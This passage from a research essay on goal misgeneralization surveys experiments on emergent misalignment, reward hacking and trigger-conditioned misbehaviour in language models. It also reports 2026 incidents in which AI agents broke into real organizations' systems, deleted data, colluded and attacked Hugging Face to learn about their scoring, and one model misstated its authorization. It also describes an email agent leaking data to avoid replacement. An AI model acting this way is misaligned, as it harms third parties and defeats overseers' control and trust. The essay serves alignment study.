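The experiments on networks that learned to add showed that equal weighting fails, but only for functions. It also fails for these simple goals, in the behavioral sense of the word. What an agent pursued outside its training distribution depended on which features its network learned easily and on what the agent had pursued before. But these regularities did not favor what the designers wanted. The agent that still valued blue diamonds after its second stage followed the same pattern as every other agent in the study.

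It is uncertain whether anyone could make such predictions for a more capable system. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm, one type of maze and at most two stages of training, with a single random seed for each agent. They also knew in advance which features mattered, because they had drawn the objects themselves. The method requires a list of the relevant features, and nobody has such a list for the goals a language model might acquire.

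## Experiments on what language models carry over from narrow training

Unlike an agent trained only on small mazes, a language model begins any later training with concepts from an enormous amount of human text, including concepts of honest and dishonest people. Since 2025, researchers have trained such models on one narrow kind of example and then tested them on subjects that the examples never mention. These experiments directly test the reply to the overfitting precedent, because in each case we can ask whether held-out examples of the narrow task would have revealed the change in the model's behavior on other subjects.

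### Insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. None of the requests mentioned security.

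The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many other kinds.

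More capable models were more affected. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in about half of cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did so less often than GPT-4o. Other researchers found the effect in open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and it grew with size in every family they tried except Gemma.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also did not have this effect if the user had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply as well as the code.

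Testing only on held-out coding requests would not have revealed the wider change. The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of these requests, which shows only that the fine-tuning had worked. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the versions trained on secure and insecure code began to differ on the alignment questions at around step 40 of training, when they already differed on held-out coding requests.

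The coin agent's behavior looked fine on every level its designers had. Here, though, anyone who read the held-out answers would have seen flawed code and might have wondered what else had changed. But the result surprised researchers in the field, so the flawed code was not an obvious warning at the time.

Emergent misalignment is close to the opposite of overfitting. A model that had only memorized 6,000 insecure scripts would have answered unrelated questions, such as those about husbands, as it did before. The harm came from the model's tendency to find a general pattern in its examples, which is also what keeps large networks from overfitting. The assumption that all functions fitting the training data are equally likely fails here too, since it predicts gibberish on unfamiliar questions and the model gave fluent, recognizably malicious answers. But the result is not a clear case of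 goal misgeneralization, since Betley and colleagues describe the misbehavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

### Broad rules and conditional rules

Many rules fit the insecure-code examples, including "write insecure code and otherwise behave normally." A model may learn the broad rule instead because that rule is simpler for a network that already has a concept of malice. Betley and colleagues cite two findings that fit this explanation. Other researchers produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of parameters only by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. Researchers also found a "misalignment direction" in a model's internal activity, and the model misbehaved less when they removed it. So a small change is enough for the broad rule. But neither finding measures how large a change the narrow rule would take, which we would need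 to know to say that the broad rule is simpler.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests whether additions to fine-tuning can block the broad change while permitting the narrow one. According to the paper, companies that let customers fine-tune their models can have difficulty detecting the broad change from the fine-tuning data alone.

A model can also learn something between the two rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models were trained on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models were asked the usual open-ended questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

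| Insecure code in the mixture | Form of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Ordinary | Below 0.4 | Below 2.1 |
| 20% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Answer as a Python string | 25.0 | 43.3 |

The helpful conversations are disambiguating examples because they contradict the rule "misbehave everywhere." The models instead learned a rule closer to "misbehave when the prompt looks like a coding task," which fits the whole mixture. Their misbehavior on such prompts still went well beyond insecure code. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations had a similar result.

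A held-out sample from the mixture would contain ordinary conversations, which the models handled well, and coding requests, which they answered with insecure code as trained. It would contain almost no ordinary questions that ask for an answer in Python. The models also passed the standard test for emergent misalignment, though its questions lie outside the training distribution. As with the inference tests of Boglioni and colleagues, success on one test outside the training distribution was poor evidence of success on another.

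In a second dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they were for fish. After training on a mixture with 20 percent fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

These results weaken Belrose and Pope's argument that a preference for smooth functions makes scheming unlikely. A request about formatting raised the rate of misaligned answers from near zero to more than a fifth, although nobody had deliberately trained a trigger into the insecure-code models. But these models respond to words in the prompt that resemble their training data. A schemer would have to work out whether it could get away with misbehaving, which the models in these experiments did not have to do.

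### Cheating that earns reward

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers wrote the bad examples on purpose. Bad behavior can also arise in reinforcement learning through reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks in realistic training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that teaching Claude to cheat also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the wider misbehavior disappeared. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

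In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently replicated both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. One came from a scenario in which the model, working as a trading assistant, could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

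The evidence on inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in another replication. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how companies train models to reason.

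Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model's answers then presented reward hacking favorably, even when challenged in debate. But after the same reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

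Both groups of models came to cheat on almost 100 percent of the problems. Testing them on new problems from the same environment would therefore have shown no difference between them, although they differed in how badly they behaved elsewhere. Similarly, the toy language models of Reizinger and colleagues had equal test loss but followed different rules on unfamiliar prompts. Asking the models what they thought of cheating would have been misleading, because the ones that approved of it as harmless became the most misaligned.

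Other documents did steer generalization as intended. About 19,000 of them described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, and after reinforcement learning, the model trained on these did so much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and malice. They used one model, one environment, and far less text than a company might use.

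Very little bad data may be enough to start the process. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models learned reward hacking when 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples contained it. The behavior returned during later reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A habit that affects one example in 100 would barely change an ordinary score on held-out fine-tuning examples.

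### Good behavior that spreads

Training can also carry over in ways developers want. Zack Davis's example was instruction following, which carries over from English to other languages. A test in English would not have revealed the ability to follow instructions in other languages either.

In a larger experiment at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

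Another version trained on beneficial behavior only in conversations about health. It did better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health, including these:

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary training | Health conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about the model's values and aims | 94.0 | 98.3 |
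| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The others are harder to explain away, because Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control with the same varied conversations as the main experiment. When they rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits, scores did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven. The change therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from the subjects of the conversations.

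Testing the model on more conversations about health could not have shown that it would cheat less on code. So the reply's central point, that developers can't learn from a held-out test what else they have taught a model, applies to good changes as well as bad ones.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran something close to the coin experiment on language models. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a preference for cheap things or a preference for American things would explain these choices. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After it, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the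 second favored pro-American positions on politics and culture.

More questions about the same cheeses would not have distinguished the two models. What each learned depended on its earlier training, as in Brown and Young's mazes. But old goals persisted in the mazes, while here the developers used the earlier stage to choose how the later one would generalize, without adding examples about art or politics to resolve the ambiguity.

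Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by causing harm, for instance by leaking company data. Training on documents that explain why a model should accept being replaced, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. In the second model, this simpler method did as well as the first when given much more fine-tuning data.

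### Limits on what carries over

Other attempts to instill values have worked less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model on about 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs behaved well, and another on documents in which they behaved badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The copy trained on good behavior did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On conversations less like the documents, the two copies did not differ consistently, and on tests where the models acted as agents, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

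Li and colleagues' documents discussed principles for the model itself to follow, and fine-tuning then gave it examples of following them. OpenAI's documents were stories about various AIs, and the later training included no examples of good values. Either difference might explain why only one method worked.

Later rewards can also undo a good character that a model has been taught. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a set of rules that included avoiding harm and never cheating on a test. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the rules gave seriously harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

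The rules still affected how the models reasoned. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with the rules wrote an argument that the rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon." The original model did this before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. The earlier training thus carried over as a habit of justifying harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, models with the rules also learned to cheat, but they cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike those in training.

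How well a trait carries over also depends on the model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to be risk-averse in decisions about money also made them risk-averse about other resources, but that Gemma models acquired the trait much more readily than Qwen models.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for both the harmful and the beneficial results. It proposes that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate the many kinds of characters who appear in human text, because predicting what people write requires modeling what they want and believe. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, we can predict how a training example will generalize by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

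Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious, or at least not a conscientious assistant, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. Similarly, someone who is careful and honest about a patient's health is less likely to cheat on a programming test. By contrast, the behavioral selection model starts from the motivations that reward would strengthen.

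Bayes' rule shows how this could explain inoculation prompting. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and that a malicious character would insert an unrequested security flaw half the time, while a helpful one would do so only 1 percent of the time. Each training example with an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 50.

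| Examples of insecure code | Odds, malicious to helpful | Probability of malice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One, unrequested | 50 to 1,000 | 5% |
| Two, unrequested | 2,500 to 1,000 | 71% |
| Three, unrequested | 125,000 to 1,000 | 99% |
| Any number, requested by the user | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

If an inoculation prompt asks for flawed code, either character would supply it, so the example doesn't change the odds. Without such a prompt, the same arithmetic would make malice nearly certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a fifth of the time. This may be partly because other characters, such as a sarcastic or careless one, also fit the examples. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating fine-tuning as only this kind of updating is probably too strong.

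In work cited by Marks and colleagues, Miles Wang and colleagues found an internal feature of GPT-4o that became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Turning the feature up increased the misbehavior, and turning it down reduced it. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened an existing feature.

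Some results fit the model less easily. OpenAI found that stories about bad AIs sometimes made the Assistant better, though they should make it worse if such stories supply characters for it to resemble. It is also unclear why an instruction that means the opposite of an inoculation prompt should bring out a malicious character. And if a single character governed everything a language model did, its scores on different alignment tests should rise and fall together, but Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation between tests of only about 0.1 across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. That is more than chance would produce but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

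If the Assistant's goals come from characters in text, as the persona selection model proposes, a counting argument should count those characters, not every conceivable goal. Almost no characters want to cover the Moon in solar panels, for example. This supports Belrose and Pope's distrust of counting goals. But human text contains plenty of characters who deceive others to get what they want, and many stories about AIs that do so. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Training could therefore select a character that schemes.

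Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behavior. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral simulator, and only the simulated character has goals. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as long as that is useful, which would make it a schemer in roughly Carlsmith's sense. They find little sign of such goals when models write text outside conversations.

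One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's influence extends beyond its own words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between two tasks, and had it predict the result. When heads meant a task Claude prefers and tails meant one it strongly dislikes, it gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across many versions of the experiment, the same network before post-training usually gave near-even odds.

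The persona selection model is most plausible when a network learns most of what it knows in pre-training and later training changes it little. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled agents without any human text, as it has in chess and Go, and such agents have no characters to imitate. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to AI assistants' behavior that year, but they think it could become one as reinforcement learning grows.

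## How far deployment differs from training

A proxy goal does harm only in cases where it leads a system to act differently than the intended goal would. If deployed systems almost never met such cases, success on held-out tests would be most of what developers need. Nora Belrose takes roughly this view. In several incidents in 2026, AI systems broke into real organizations' computers during tests, which provides some evidence on whether she is right.

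### Belrose and Kokotajlo on the size of the shift

In response to Belrose and Pope, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that training selects for good behavior only in scenarios from the training distribution, which may not be the ones a system is likely to encounter. Belrose replied that the shift from training to deployment is mild, that systems are regularly retrained, and that the shift would matter a lot only to someone who already believed the system was scheming and would exploit the smallest difference.

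Kokotajlo answered with an example. Suppose that every training photograph with a tank shows daylight and every one without a tank shows night. A classifier trained on them might learn to detect daylight. It would be reasonable to worry about this in advance, even if someone objected that the difference between training and use matters only to people who already think the network detects daylight. Kokotajlo's reasoning is right, because the training data fit both rules equally well and a daylight detector can fail at night without scheming. But the example doesn't show how often real training data have this problem.

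Belrose asked what large shifts he expected. He replied that some happen already, such as Google's Gemini producing pictures of ethnically diverse Nazis, which its developers had presumably not rewarded in training. He was more concerned about future systems that act on their own in the real world. Companies might trust them to run AI research in huge data centers and design their own successors. Eventually such a system might have a real chance to seize power. By then its understanding of its situation, and even of ideas like honesty, might have changed a good deal since training.

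On retraining, Kokotajlo pointed out that evolution never stopped acting on humans either. The effect of retraining depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast circumstances change, and he said he would love to see someone model this. Developers can retrain a model far faster than evolution can change a species, but AI agents may also change their own circumstances much faster than people do.

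Belrose and Pope's phrase "likely to encounter" caused a separate dispute. The commenter who had raised falling birth rates pointed out that Belrose had answered about "relevant" scenarios instead, and that people did encounter the modern world. Belrose called this nitpicking, because without some time horizon the phrase would include the heat death of the universe. David Johnston suggested using the time horizon of the people who build the system. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how unlikely a scenario has to be before developers can ignore it, since a situation that arises once in a million uses will arise about a thousand times in a billion.

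### Low stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a setting in which distribution shift does little damage. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly until developers retrain it on the new cases. AI systems must also be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training before then.

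Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before training catches up, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose a decision can cost at most \$1, 10,000 decisions pass before training catches up, and the system makes a trillion decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is 10,000 × 1,000,000 = \$10 billion, or one cent per decision, and this average keeps shrinking as the system makes more decisions. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, then $\rho$ is the whole amount at stake and the limit exceeds it, so the formula doesn't rule out losing everything.

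Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, though Christiano expects a similar limit to hold. He also assumes that developers can recognize a bad decision. If they cannot, he warns, a situation could deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand.

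Belrose's answer works well for low-stakes uses, which include much of what people do with AI now. If a model produces an embarrassing picture, developers can notice the mistake and correct it. One later reader of Christiano's proposal thought that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, and noted that many accounts of AI risk had come to rely more on abrupt and irreversible acts by a deceptive system. Retraining can't help with those acts because it can only correct a system after a failure.

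### What 100,000 clean tests leave open

For disasters, then, developers have to rely on testing beforehand. Suppose a system passes 100,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.00003.$$

The tests therefore put a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 100,000 uses. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 30,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

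Developers can tolerate 30,000 failures if each is just a clumsy answer, and they could start correcting the problem after the first few. The same test record is not reassuring when even one failure could be irreversible.

This calculation also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. If 1 percent of the billion uses were of a kind the tests never included, any number of those 10 million could fail, whatever the test results.

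### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published an alignment assessment of all four in September. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them internet access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

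| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Lost its practice target when the target shut down, broke into an unrelated organization's system, and stopped on recognizing a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
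| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and broke into an outside machine |

Another configuration error had prevented the early version of Opus 4.6 from ending its task.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training, and found no other case of similar severity. This supports Belrose's view that such situations are rare. But a rate based on all those transcripts would mean little, because in most of them the model had no opportunity to cause such an incident. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, about 2 per 100,000. At that rate, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of seeing no incidents in 100,000 tests of the same kind.

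The shift was also mild in one sense, because the exercise looked much as the testers had intended, except that some of the systems the model could reach were real. The effects of a model's actions can thus differ greatly even when what it sees differs only slightly.

### Mistaken beliefs

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written in their reasoning.

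Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence that its surroundings were real. Fresh copies of the model, which Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately, judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly reasoned that the systems were real in about 1 percent of its steps. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the researchers described their question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

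Researchers can test a mistaken belief more directly by correcting it. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with one thing changed and recorded how often the model kept acting against its target.

| Model | Change | Continued without the change | Continued with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% |
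| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning that the situation was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 recognized from the start that the company was real, but it made a careless mistake about whether it had permission. When asked whether it was authorized, it answered yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had authorized it, it always answered that nobody had.

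When Mythos 5 saw signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued the attack just as often, which an honest mistake doesn't explain. Telling it plainly that the target was real did stop it from attacking by the original route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its beliefs therefore had some effect on what it did, but only overwhelming evidence changed its behavior.

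Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false statement that it was offline can't explain this case, though the model might still have thought that what it found was simulated.

### Habits and goals

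If training had rewarded this behavior, no distribution shift would be needed to explain it. Anthropic searched its training records and found that Mythos 5 had sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in a "sandbox anyway." This occurred in about 0.025 percent of training episodes, mostly in flawed tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. Anthropic found no single root cause, but reward does not seem to have been strengthening the behavior, which fell from 0.65 to 0.14 percent of episodes in the affected kinds of task as training went on.

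In those training episodes, the model was right that nothing was real. Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward this conclusion whenever they are uncertain, because many training environments are simulations. "This is a simulation" would then be a shortcut like those image classifiers learn, since it is usually true in training but false on the open internet. But this shortcut doesn't explain why Mythos 5 carried on at the same rate when it had more reason for doubt.

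An unintended goal could explain that. In training, "finish the task" and "finish the task if you can do so legitimately" earn the same reward whenever a legitimate solution exists. The two goals lead to different behavior when no legitimate solution exists, which was the situation the research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 faced after they lost their targets.

Anthropic had built some disambiguating examples for this by making tasks impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers continued training from an earlier stage of Mythos 5 with a wider set of environments that taught appropriate limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the resulting model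 averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Still, a system with a fixed goal of finishing the task would have been harder to stop. When Anthropic let the research model give up without penalty, it always did so within four steps of finding that its target was gone. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. A strong tendency to keep going, which also distorts how the model interprets evidence, fits these results better than an honest mistake or a settled goal does.

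The models showed little sign of scheming. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The models also behaved worse when they thought they were being tested, whereas a schemer, as Carlsmith describes it, would behave better.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident in July 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident. It was written by researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Less than three days later, some were breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing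 AI models and data, and about 700 eventually took part. Regular retraining could hardly have kept up with behavior that changed this quickly.

METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
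| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could reach | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scoring program was the main motive for around 60 percent of them. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

A mistaken belief about whether the target was real explains less here than it did for Mythos 5. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and METR saw no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. This belief explains why they wanted information about the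 scoring, but not why they were willing to attack another company to get it.

The agents' interest in their scores resembles the fitness-seeking that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. But some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it thought its own run could no longer succeed. Several of these agents did think that about their runs.

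OpenAI has said that some of this behavior had already appeared in training, where its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May. If training also rewarded what they did on the boards, the cause was partly faulty reward rather than distribution shift. Anthropic's replication in a simplified simulation gives this explanation some support. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38 percent of runs. This fits the laboratory evidence that cheating learned in training can spread, though it doesn't show that the same thing happened at OpenAI.

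### Evidence from uncontrolled incidents

A single incident proves that a system will do something under some real conditions. These incidents also prove that testing before release can miss such behavior. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

But incidents can't show how often deployed systems will behave this way. All of these happened during hacking tests with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

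Incidents alone are also not enough to separate the possible causes, because several unusual conditions occurred together. Replays help by changing one condition at a time, but they start partway through a transcript in which the model may already have been misbehaving. METR could not run replays on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because it had no access to that model. Its investigation also did not cover how the behavior originated in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

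Results from Anthropic's newer models give some support to Belrose's point about retraining. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had also become less common in recent models before Anthropic began tracking it closely. However, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The experiment therefore can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation.
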